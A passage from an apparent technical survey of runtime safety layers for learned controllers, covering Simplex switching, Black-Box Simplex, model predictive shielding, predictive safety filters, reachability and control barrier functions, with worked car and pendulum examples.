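If the same threshold determines both when the fallback takes over and when the generator regains control, the system can switch rapidly between the two. On the pendulum, one period under the fallback might reduce xᵀPx from 1.00 to 0.98. The generator would then regain control, push the value over 1 and lose control again. With a control period of 4 ms, this cycle could repeat 125 times a second.

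A milder version occurs with the car. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 11.3 m, and the generator keeps commanding +2 m/s². The layer brakes for two periods, and the car is then at 9 m/s with a gap of 9.40 m. Accelerating now requires a gap of only 9.37 m, so the monitor gives control back. The generator accelerates for one period and uses up almost the whole margin. The layer then has to brake until the car has nearly stopped, so the brief acceleration jolts the passengers for no benefit.

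Hysteresis prevents this by making the condition for return stricter than the condition for takeover. Nesti and colleagues switch to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 but return control only when it falls below 0.1. For the car, the rule might return control only when the gap is twice the braking distance. Starting from the same 11.3 m, the layer would then brake for 1.3 s, until the car had slowed to 3.5 m/s. The ride is steadier, but the car loses much more speed before the generator regains control.

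A dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a minimum period so that the disturbance can die down. It is easy to implement, but a fixed time may be too long for a small disturbance and too short for a large one. Phan and colleagues propose that the monitor simulate the generator for a number of steps and return control only if no new takeover would occur in that time. Their simpler alternative requires the state to be far enough from the switching boundary.

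*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) limits the total number of switches. A learned controller can regain control only after a measure of the remaining distance to the goal has fallen by at least a fixed amount. The distance is finite, so the system can switch only finitely many times before it reaches the goal.

### SOTER and the fallback that ran late

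*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turns these rules into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies a generator, a fallback, a safe set and a smaller "safer" set, and the framework produces the monitor. Every Δ seconds, the monitor checks whether any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds. If so, the fallback takes over and keeps control until the robot is in the safer set.

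The look-ahead covers two periods because the fallback may not start until one period after the decision. The proof requires that the fallback keep the robot in the safe set and that every state in the safer set be at least 2Δ from danger. Its only assumption about the generator is the range of commands the generator can issue.

This caution makes the monitor switch earlier. If Δ is 0.1 s and the example car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², in 0.2 s it could cover 2.04 m and reach 10.4 m/s. It would then need 10.82 m to stop. A SOTER monitor would therefore switch at 12.9 m instead of 11.4 m, even if the generator was about to brake.

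Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a surveillance drone with separate layers for motion, route planning and battery charge. The battery layer lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and it returns control only when the charge is above 85%. The drone completed one test circuit in 10 s using the generator alone, but this could cause collisions. It took 24 s using the fallback alone and 14 s when the framework switched between the two.

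In 104 hours of simulated flight, the generators were in control more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks averted 109 potential failures. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had triggered a switch to the fallback, but the computer did not run it soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, to prevent such crashes. Their proof depends on the fallback running on schedule, so the crashes do not contradict it.

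Nesti and colleagues later addressed timing directly. They ran the network in one isolated part of the computer and the monitor and fallback in another. The pendulum's monitor also switched to the fallback if the network didn't deliver a new command. The network's commands took up to 3.98 ms to arrive, almost the entire 4 ms period.

### Controllers that learn while they run

A monitor that switches permanently to the backup at the first breach is poorly suited to a controller that adapts during operation. Such a controller makes its worst mistakes early, while its estimates are still poor, so the monitor removes it before any later improvement can be used.

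Phan and colleagues instead train the neural generator while the fallback is in control. The generator continues to propose actions, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulator predicts where each action would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The generator can then regain control and is less likely to repeat the mistake.

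The training signal made a large difference to whether generators proposed unrecoverable actions in a comparison of two methods on an inverted pendulum. One method replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained on the replacement, while the other penalised the unrecoverable action. In tests from 1,000 starting states, generators trained by the first method proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, and those trained by the second never did. Training only on corrected actions does little to discourage a generator from proposing actions that need correction.

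A monitor could also set a deadline for recovery instead of latching at the first breach. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates an adaptive controller that starts outside the safe set with some of the system's parameters unknown. It entered the set after 0.53 s, well within a calculated limit of 2.32 s, and stayed there. A naive controller entered after 0.71 s but soon left. Latching at the first breach would have rejected both controllers at the start, but a deadline combined with a check that the state stays inside the set would have rejected only the naive one.

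A fallback controller can also be required to recover by a deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a controller that switches among several backup gains, at each step choosing the one expected to most reduce a quantity like xᵀPx. This may not give the fastest possible recovery, but it provably meets a set deadline. A deadline makes sense only if the boundary being crossed lies some distance short of the failure set, because a car that has already hit the obstacle cannot recover.

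### Several fallbacks instead of one

A layer with several fallbacks can leave the generator more freedom, because each fallback has its own recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues tried this on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Their monitor accepts an action if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. Engineers calculate the regions in advance for different path curvatures, and the monitor uses only those that match the bend ahead.

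One safety layer had two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that usually recovered sooner. In simulations where the steering reversed for three seconds, it let the robot drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before switching, compared with 0.41 m or 0.39 m when the layer had only one of the fallbacks. Using both gave the robot only slightly more freedom. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path in 4,000 runs.

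Those simulations used the proof's equations, which left out wheel slip and slow actuators. On the real robot, looking ahead one period of 0.05 s failed in every configuration, with deviations between 5.4 and 11.4 m. Looking ahead 0.5 s was enough with either fallback alone but not always with both, and 0.75 s kept all deviations below 0.7 m. The robot's safety at 0.75 s came from tuning on the actual machine, and the original proof does not cover it.

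The layer, using a look-ahead of 0.6 s, also supervised a neural network that had learned from a human driver. Over three runs on an urban track, the layer intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path.

### Learning when to switch

The monitor can also be learned. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses between the generator and the fallback at each step. Training rewards the network each time it uses the generator and penalizes it for entering an unsafe state.

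The penalty has to outweigh anything the network could gain by risking a crash. Let r be the largest reward per step, γ the discount factor that makes later rewards count less, and n the number of states. Miller and colleagues set the penalty to

r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

The rewards in a run can add up to at most r/(1 − γ). If a deterministic system with a fixed switching rule ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within n steps, because after that it must repeat a state. Dividing by γⁿ therefore makes the penalty large enough to outweigh the rewards even for the latest possible crash. Any run with a crash then has a negative total, and a safe run's total is never negative, so the best policy is safe whenever a safe one exists.

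With γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1, the formula gives a penalty of about 10²⁴ for the example car's 10,000-cell grid. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of a run, which lowers the penalty to about 420 for a run of 150 steps.

They compared the network with a baseline that switches when the reachable set touches an unsafe state. The table gives the share of time each used the generator, averaged over 100 runs with varied conditions.

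| Task | Baseline | Learned switching |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car at constant speed | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Following a vehicle on a circular path | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same task with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Following an aircraft among ground obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The learned rule left the generator in control for much more time than the baseline did in three tasks, and for less time in the other two, where training had found a safe policy but not the best one. Neither method had a safety violation in these runs. In the aircraft task, the network decided in under 4 ms, compared with nearly 200 ms for the baseline.

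The proof applies to the best possible policy, which training is not guaranteed to find. A hundred runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 3%. The switching network for the car-following task has more than 500,000 parameters, so this design puts a component that is hard to verify where Simplex was supposed to have a simple one. The network seems better suited to proposing a switching rule for engineers to verify than to serving as the final safeguard.

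### A fallback proved safe in advance

The main drawback of Simplex is that engineers must prove before deployment that the fallback can recover from every state in its region. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery mode, but its design still needs an accurate model of the machine's behaviour during recovery. For the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues described the state with two numbers, the distance from the path and the error in heading. Verifying one fallback still took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so checking all 24 candidate settings one after another would take about 40 hours.

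The need for a proof also affects which fallback engineers choose. Jäger and colleagues chose a simple steering law and simplified it further because their bounds were otherwise too loose. A simple fallback often has a small recoverable region, so the layer must interrupt the generator earlier. More capable controllers, including neural networks and controllers that re-plan at every step, could recover from more situations but are difficult to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof, so such controllers can serve as fallbacks.

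## Checking a backup plan before every action

At any moment, a machine needs only one fallback plan that works from the state it is about to enter, rather than a fallback proved for a whole region of states. Some safety layers look for such a plan while the machine runs. They accept a proposed action only if it is the first step of a complete plan that ends in a permanently safe state, such as a car at a standstill. Many also store the last plan that passed, so that the machine can follow it if the next check fails.

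The idea is older than today's learned controllers. Mehmood and colleagues credit Schouwenaars and colleagues with planning trajectories for uncrewed aircraft in the 2000s that always ended in a safe invariant set. If the planner later failed to find a new trajectory, the aircraft could follow the rest of the old one as a backup. That method required one kind of optimising planner, whereas the Black-Box Simplex architecture works with any planner, including one that is sometimes wrong.

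### One period of Black-Box Simplex

In this architecture the fallback is a planner that outputs a sequence of commands. Nobody has verified either the planner or the generator. Each control period runs as follows:

1. The generator proposes a command for the current state.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan that begins with this command and continues with commands of its own.
3. The monitor predicts where the candidate would take the machine and checks whether the plan is permanently safe.
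4. If the candidate passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, the monitor discards it and keeps the stored plan.
5. The actuators carry out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan. If the plan has only one command left, the command stays and repeats.

A plan is permanently safe if the machine can carry out the plan's commands in order, and then repeat the last one forever, without entering the failure set under any allowed disturbance.

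For the example car, a plan needs only two commands: the generator's proposal for one period, then full braking, which also holds the car once it has stopped. Suppose the car is 12 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the generator proposes +2 m/s². Under this plan the car would stop after 11.41 m, so the monitor accepts it and the car accelerates. One period later the gap is 10.99 m and the speed is 10.2 m/s. The generator proposes +2 m/s² again, but the car would now need 11.85 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the plan. The car follows the stored command to brake and stops about 0.6 m short of the obstacle.

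With full braking as the only backup, this gives the same result as classical Simplex. But if the planner can also steer and the next lane is empty, it can propose a swerve as the rest of the plan, and the monitor can let the car come closer than a braking plan would allow. Nobody has to work out in advance all the states from which swerving succeeds.

### Why a bad planner cannot cause a crash

The safety theorem assumes that the machine starts with a permanently safe plan stored and that the monitor is correct, meaning it accepts only permanently safe plans. Under these assumptions, the machine never enters the failure set, no matter what the generator and the fallback produce.

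The proof uses induction on the control period to show that, at the start of every period, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. This holds in the first period by assumption. Suppose it holds in period k. After the check, the store contains either the old plan, which is safe by the induction hypothesis, or a new plan that a correct monitor has accepted. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan. By the definition of permanent safety, the next state is outside the failure set under every allowed disturbance, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there. The claim therefore holds in period k + 1.

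The proof uses no property of the fallback. But a monitor that rejects every plan is also correct, and it would leave the car parked for ever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The generator keeps full control if three conditions hold:

- every command it proposes can begin some permanently safe plan;
- the fallback always finds such a plan when one exists;
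- the monitor accepts every permanently safe plan.

A suitable plan exists, the fallback finds one that starts with the generator's own command, and the monitor accepts it. Real planners can miss such a plan and real monitors can reject it, so experiments are needed to measure how much freedom the generator keeps.

### Robots and F-16s crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start at rest around a circle of radius 10 and must swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of one another. The generator and the fallback are both numerical optimisers. The generator steers the robots towards their targets, while the fallback steers them all out of the circle. To provoke errors, Mehmood and colleagues limited how many iterations the optimisers could run.

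With seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan, which moved them safely apart. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the candidate plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

This monitor counts a plan as permanently safe if the robots stay far enough apart throughout and the straight paths they would follow afterwards do not cross. The second condition is slightly too weak, because a fast robot can overtake a slow one on a parallel path only 1 unit away. It would be better to check that each pair is already moving apart at the end of the plan, because two objects moving apart at constant velocities never come closer again.

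The second case study applies a test of that kind to simulated F-16s flying at 807 feet per second. The generator sends each aircraft straight across a circle, so without intervention they would all meet at the centre. The fallback consists of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks advise turns for one aircraft facing one intruder, and Mehmood and colleagues extended them to larger groups. The monitor requires the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

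| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case is the most informative about permissiveness. The networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary, while the monitor let the aircraft fly nearly straight. With 15 aircraft, the group flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

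The monitor can handle the 240 state variables of 15 aircraft because it follows only one plan from one state. Grid methods for computing the largest safe set can handle only about six variables. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft, so one processor would need about 16 s to simulate a minute of flight for all 15. Since the aircraft choose new commands every 2 s, real use would require faster code or several processors. The aircraft simulations also left out disturbances.

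### Simulating a fixed fallback

Model predictive shielding replaces the planner with a fixed fallback controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a monitor that simulates the generator's action for one step and then the fallback for up to N steps. The monitor accepts the action if the simulated machine reaches a known invariant set without failing on the way. The layer need not store a plan, because the fallback computes its next command from the machine's current state. The safety proof otherwise uses the same induction.

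Bastani builds the fallback from two controllers. One brings the machine close to a resting point, such as standing upright for a robot, and the other keeps it there. Only the second needs a proof in advance. The first can be a neural network because the simulation tests it every time.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. The generator had trained on runs of 200 steps, and over that length it was safe without the shield. Over runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, while all of them were safe with it. A version of the shield without the recovery controller was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because the shield could accept only actions that left the pole inside the balancing controller's small region.

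The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. It estimates the chance of recovery by sampling many possible futures, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), so its guarantee is probabilistic. A fixed fallback also usually ignores the task, so the safety layer in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for the way back to safety that earns the most reward. Engineers can also use simulations of a fallback to build a barrier function, then use it to correct actions smoothly instead of switching to the fallback.

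### Brakes that may be weak

A simulation follows one possible trajectory. If the car's brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the monitor has to cover every possible trajectory by computing reachable sets. For example, under the same plan, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for one period, then brakes fully.

| Time since braking began | Possible speed | Possible distance from the start |
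|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.2 m/s | 1.01 m |
| 1 s | 5.2 to 6.2 m/s | 8.71 to 9.21 m |
| 2 s | 0.2 to 2.2 m/s | 11.41 to 13.41 m |
| Stopped | 0 m/s | 11.41 to 14.02 m |

The monitor may accept the plan only if the far end of every range is short of the obstacle. This increases the required gap from 11.4 m to 14.0 m. Holding the speed for one period requires 13.5 m instead of 11 m.

With more variables, the ranges become many-dimensional shapes. Mehmood and colleagues used zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments together and which take very little computation to transform with linear equations. For the seven robots, with 28 state variables and a small disturbance on every position and velocity, the calculation took about 2 ms on a laptop. Those robots have linear dynamics, and reachable sets are far harder to compute for large nonlinear systems such as the group of F-16s.

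Reachable sets also grow quickly when a plan fixes all its commands in advance, because the plan does not react to errors. Many designers therefore add feedback to the plan. A car that is ahead of its predicted position can then brake harder, unless it is already braking at full force.

### Letting an optimiser write the plan

A predictive safety filter searches for the plan and the smallest correction together. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, state the basic version as an optimisation problem. Let g be the generator's proposal, N the number of periods in the plan, and f the dynamics model. In every period the filter chooses commands u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that

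minimise ‖g − u₀‖

subject to

x₀ = the current state

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1

xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, N − 1

x_N ∈ T.

X is the set of states that meet the safety constraints, U is the set of commands the actuators can deliver, and T is the terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on. If the proposed command can begin an acceptable plan, the filter passes it unchanged. The machine carries out only the first command, u₀, and the filter solves the problem again in the next period.

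Suppose the car is 11.2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, its brakes reliably deliver 5 m/s², and the generator proposes +2 m/s². Black-Box Simplex would reject the proposal and follow its stored plan, which might mean full braking. A predictive filter would instead command an acceleration of about 0.97 m/s², which still leaves the car enough room to brake to a stop.

The safety argument depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one in the next period. Suppose the filter has a plan of N commands that ends in T, and the machine carries out the first command. The remaining N − 1 commands still lead to T. If T is invariant under its controller, the filter can add one command from that controller to get a new plan of N commands that ends in T. This plan may not be the best one, but it solves the next period's problem.

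A tube-based filter extends the argument to uncertain models. It plans a nominal trajectory and surrounds it with a tube that contains the true state, either for every allowed disturbance or, in Wabersich and Zeilinger's version, with a chosen probability. The filter then tightens the constraints by the width of the tube. For the car, it could plan with a braking rate of 4.5 m/s². The position error is then at most 0.25 m after one second of braking and 1 m after two, so the planned position has to stay at least that far from the obstacle.

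### Terminal sets that are too small

The choice of T can limit the generator severely. If T contains only states in which the car is stopped and the plan covers one second, the filter can never let the car exceed 5 m/s, because the car could not stop from a higher speed before the plan ends. To allow higher speeds, the designer can lengthen the plan, which takes more computation, or enlarge T, for example to include every state from which full braking avoids the obstacle.

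For most machines, a large terminal set is hard to find. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) illustrates this with an inverted pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. The invariant set derived from a standard linear controller covers only a small part of the allowed states. A switching filter has to keep the pendulum inside that set, while a predictive filter can use it as the terminal set T and let the pendulum leave, as long as a plan leads back within N periods.

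### When no plan arrives in time

A check that takes too long is the easiest failure to handle. The monitor stops the calculation at a deadline and treats the missing answer as a rejection, so the machine follows the stored plan. Bastani points out that a shield with a fixed fallback can use the same rule. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the generator and the planner on separate hardware, so that a crash or an endless loop in either cannot stop the monitor.

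An optimiser may also report that the problem has no solution, even with a perfect model. Wabersich and Zeilinger require T's controller to keep the machine within its constraints, but not to keep it in T. Adding one more command to an old plan may therefore take the machine outside T. Their filter shortens the plan by one period for each period since the optimiser last succeeded. The rest of the old plan always solves this shorter problem. If the optimiser keeps failing, the machine reaches T after N periods and T's controller takes over.

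If the model is wrong, the old plan may not work either. Suppose the car's plan assumes 5 m/s² of braking, but the brakes weaken to 4 m/s² when the car is 11 m from the obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s. It now needs 12.5 m to stop, so no acceptable plan exists, and a filter that only reports this gives the car no action to take. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which a plan may violate for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the machine back towards states where the original problem can be solved. The machine approaches those states asymptotically, so it may violate a constraint on the way. The car in this example cannot avoid a collision, but braking still makes it less severe.

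### Models learned from data

When the dynamics model is learned from data, the optimiser can choose an unsafe action because the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome. The basic filter of 2018 already includes a constraint that keeps plans within the region where the model is known to be accurate, but that region is hard to identify for a neural network.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. Where data are plentiful the networks should agree, and where data are scarce they tend to disagree. For each predicted variable the filter calculates

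certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance).

With a noise variance of 0.04, the certainty is 0.8 when the disagreement variance is 0.01 and falls to 0.2 when the disagreement variance rises to 0.16. The filter accepts a plan only if the average certainty stays above a threshold throughout. It also surrounds the plan with reachable sets that allow for noise and calculation errors.

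Frauenknecht and colleagues report much safer exploration than with earlier neural-network filters, and performance similar to that of ordinary model-based reinforcement learning. However, they tested a simplified version of the method they prove safe. The proof also assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever certainty is high. If the networks all made the same wrong prediction, that assumption would fail without triggering the constraint.

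### Separate plans for travel and emergencies

On the road, the largest uncertainty is often what other people will do, and a car that always planned for the worst would hardly move. Magdici and Althoff proposed fail-safe motion planning for autonomous vehicles in 2016, and Pek and colleagues developed it further in 2020. In the 2016 method, as Mehmood and colleagues describe it, the vehicle plans around the most likely movements of other vehicles but keeps an emergency manoeuvre available in case they move differently.

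Suppose the obstacle is a lorry waiting at a junction, and the generator predicts that it will drive off. The intended plan is to continue at 10 m/s. The fail-safe plan is to brake to a stop behind the lorry, assuming it stays where it is. From 30 m away, the car can follow the intended plan for about two seconds before it must brake. If the lorry drives off in that time, the car continues without slowing down. Otherwise, it stops safely behind the lorry. The guarantee covers only those movements of other road users that the fail-safe plan allows for.

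Alsterda and colleagues applied contingency model predictive control to automated vehicles in 2019. The method computes a normal plan and an emergency plan together and requires both to start with the same command, so the car can carry out that command before it knows which plan it will need. Mehmood and colleagues note that one specialised optimiser has to produce both plans, while Black-Box Simplex can combine a generator and a fallback of any design.

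### Checking neural certificates during operation

Some learned controllers come with a certificate, a function of the state that proves safety if it satisfies certain conditions everywhere. Barrier functions are the usual example. A neural network can represent the certificate, but proving its conditions over the whole state space often takes too much computation. Recent work checks only the states the machine may soon reach, as plan checking does.

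Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compute every state the machine could reach within a short horizon, given the limits on its commands. If this region touches unsafe states, their monitor verifies the certificate along the part of its boundary inside the region. Their networks are piecewise linear, so checking each piece involves only a set of linear inequalities.

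The monitor has to check further ahead than the duration of the fail-safe response. If a check takes up to one period ε, its result arrives one period late and has to remain valid for another period, until the next result. If the fail-safe response needs time h, the check must therefore cover 2ε + h. The example car needs 2 s to stop from 10 m/s, so with a period of 0.1 s its monitor would have to check 2.2 s ahead.

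Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. Full verification of a certificate network with eight layers of 16 units had not finished after two hours, but the runtime checks took less than 16 ms on average, well within the 100 ms control period. For an even larger network, which full verification had shown to be invalid, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4 s lookahead and in 181 with a 20 s lookahead. However, the proof requires every check to finish on time, which an average does not establish, and checks take longest near the edge of the certified region, where a delay matters most.

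A monitor can also test a certificate statistically, without a dynamics model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, consider certificates for random disturbances. Such a certificate gives each state a number B that is at least 1 outside the safe region, and if the certificate is valid, B never rises on average. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and in each period multiplies it by

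1 + λ × (change in B),

where it chooses the stake λ before seeing the change. If the certificate is valid, the score cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 10, a run with a valid certificate thus has at most a 10% chance of setting one off, however often the monitor checks.

Cao and colleagues used the test to supervise a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model that maps images and instructions to actions. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention, and in 19 when its brakes were set to lock on an alarm. To get early alarms, they lowered the initial threshold, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although none occurred in the runs without faults. In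 some of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the test had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm. The test can reveal that a certificate no longer holds for the machine, but it is too slow to be the only protection against a sudden fault.

A safety layer that intervenes at the same place on every trip wastes time if the surroundings have changed permanently. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead repair the certificate around a new obstacle. They draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old certificate outside it and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network inside it. If that fails, they also adjust the controller inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both the certificate and the controller there. Finally, they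 check movements into and out of the box.

On four small control problems, the repair method handled every new obstacle, while complete retraining usually failed to finish within two hours. In one problem with three new obstacles, a conventional shield intervened 1,354 times over 200 runs and used 573 s of computing time, with a 97% success rate. The repaired system used 96 s, including the repairs, and succeeded every time. The individual repairs Lv and colleagues list took from 11 s to more than 15 minutes. A car at 10 m/s covers 110 m in 11 s, so it would still need a backup plan the first time it met a new obstacle.

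## Correcting actions at the edge of a safe set: reachability and barrier functions

A safety layer that has the safe set in advance can calculate how close a proposed action would bring the machine to the edge of the set, and correct the action well before the machine gets there. It does not have to find a backup plan in every period. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set. Barrier functions describe a safe set that need not be the largest, and limit how fast the machine may approach its edge.

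### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models safety as a game. The controller chooses actions to keep the machine out of the failure set, and an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances, such as wind, within an assumed bound to push it in. A controller that beats this opponent is safe under any disturbance within that bound.

Rufus Isaacs studied games of pursuit and escape at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Hsu and colleagues recount how Isaacs replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the evader is caught with a score, the smallest distance between the two players during the game. The pursuer minimises this distance and the evader maximises it. The best strategies for the scored game are also best for the original one.

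In a safety problem, the score comes from a margin g(x) that is negative exactly in the failure set. For the example car, g is the gap d. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if both players play perfectly from state x, and it satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin after the next step. The opponent has the advantage of choosing the disturbance w after seeing the action u.

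A computer solves the equation backwards. It starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side again and again until V stops changing. Take the car at 10 m/s with reliable brakes. The first pass lowers V from d to d − 0.975, because the car covers 0.975 m in one period of full braking. After ten passes V is d − 7.5, and after twenty it is d − 10. By then the car has stopped, so further passes change nothing. For a general speed the result is

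V = d − v²/10,

and the states with V ≥ 0 are the largest safe set.

If the opponent can weaken the brakes to 4 m/s², V becomes d − v²/8. At 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m, V falls from 2 m to −0.5 m, so the state is no longer safe.

The value function gives the perfect filter. The monitor passes an action if V stays non-negative at the next state under every allowed disturbance, and otherwise the layer takes the action that maximises V. For the car, the layer accepts +2 m/s² until the gap is about 11.4 m and then brakes fully. Simplex behaves exactly the same way with the same fallback, including the chatter at the edge of the safe set.

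Few machines have a value function V that can be written as a short formula. The standard program stores V on a grid and, in every pass, tries the possible actions and disturbances in every cell. Each new state variable multiplies the number of cells, so with 100 values per variable and four bytes per cell, six variables need 4 terabytes of memory and seven need 400. Hsu and colleagues list ways to raise the limit of about six variables, such as splitting systems into smaller parts, starting from better initial guesses and designing special hardware.

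### Limiting the approach to the edge

Control barrier functions give up the demand for the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues credit the idea to Wieland and colleagues and its later refinement to Ames and colleagues. The designer supplies a function h that is non-negative on some safe set, and the safety layer allows only actions that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, where h is large, h can fall quickly, but it cannot fall at all at the edge, where h is zero. The condition guarantees that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts in the set stays there.

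The car's value function can serve as its barrier function, h = d − v²/10. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives

ḣ = −v − (v/5)u.

Let α be 0.5 per second. At 10 m/s the condition is −10 − 2u ≥ −0.5h, or

u ≤ 5(0.05h − 1).

| Gap at 10 m/s | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 38 m | 28 m | +2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 14 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² |
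| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

The layer passes the generator's request for +2 m/s² unchanged until the gap is 38 m. At smaller gaps, it reduces the requested acceleration, and a car still travelling at 10 m/s when the gap is 14 m must brake at 4 m/s².

A car under this layer would normally be slower by then. Suppose it starts at 10 m/s with a gap of 38 m, and the generator keeps requesting +2 m/s². Its speed peaks at about 10.5 m/s, and it never brakes harder than about 2.6 m/s². Under a switching layer, the same car would accelerate to about 13.4 m/s and then brake at the full 5 m/s² from a gap of 18 m, which is also safe but throws its passengers forward.

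The barrier layer gives a smooth ride but is less permissive. At 10 m/s and a gap of 20 m it already makes the car brake, although the car could safely hold its speed for another 9 m. The car also approaches the obstacle ever more slowly, which wastes time. A larger α delays the correction. With α = 2 per second, the request for +2 m/s² passes unchanged until the gap shrinks to 17 m. Hsu and colleagues show that α must stay below one divided by the control period, which is 10 per second for this car. At that limit the correction begins at 11.4 m, so late switching is roughly the extreme case of the barrier condition.

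### The nearest acceptable action

For a single acceleration, correction just means taking the lower of the proposal and the limit. A machine with several actuators has many acceptable actions, and the layer has to pick one. Most barrier methods assume that the state changes at a rate F(x) + G(x)u, so that the action enters linearly. If p is the generator's proposal and U the set of actions the actuators can deliver, the layer solves

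minimise ‖u − p‖²

subject to

∇h·F(x) + ∇h·G(x)u ≥ −αh(x) and u ∈ U,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers handle small ones very quickly. The barrier condition cuts the space of actions in two along a flat boundary. An acceptable proposal passes unchanged, and an unacceptable one moves to the nearest point on the acceptable side.

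Without actuator limits the answer has a formula, which van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, write in a form equivalent to

u = p + max(0, −a/b) × (∇h·G)ᵀ.

Here a is the amount by which the proposal satisfies the condition, negative if the proposal violates it, and b is the squared length of ∇h·G. For the car at 14 m and 10 m/s, ∇h·G is −2, b is 4 and a is −12. The correction is therefore −6 m/s², which changes the proposed acceleration from +2 to −4 m/s², as in the table.

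The condition holds only at the instant the layer checks it, but the machine carries out each action for a whole period. Hsu and colleagues note that practical versions add a small margin to allow for this. Schoellig and colleagues describe a discrete-time version that checks the next state directly.

### Barriers that the brakes cannot enforce

A function is a valid barrier only if, at every state in its safe set, some action within the actuator limits satisfies the condition. The car's function meets this requirement because its formula includes the braking limit. At the edge of the safe set, the condition requires braking at exactly 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver.

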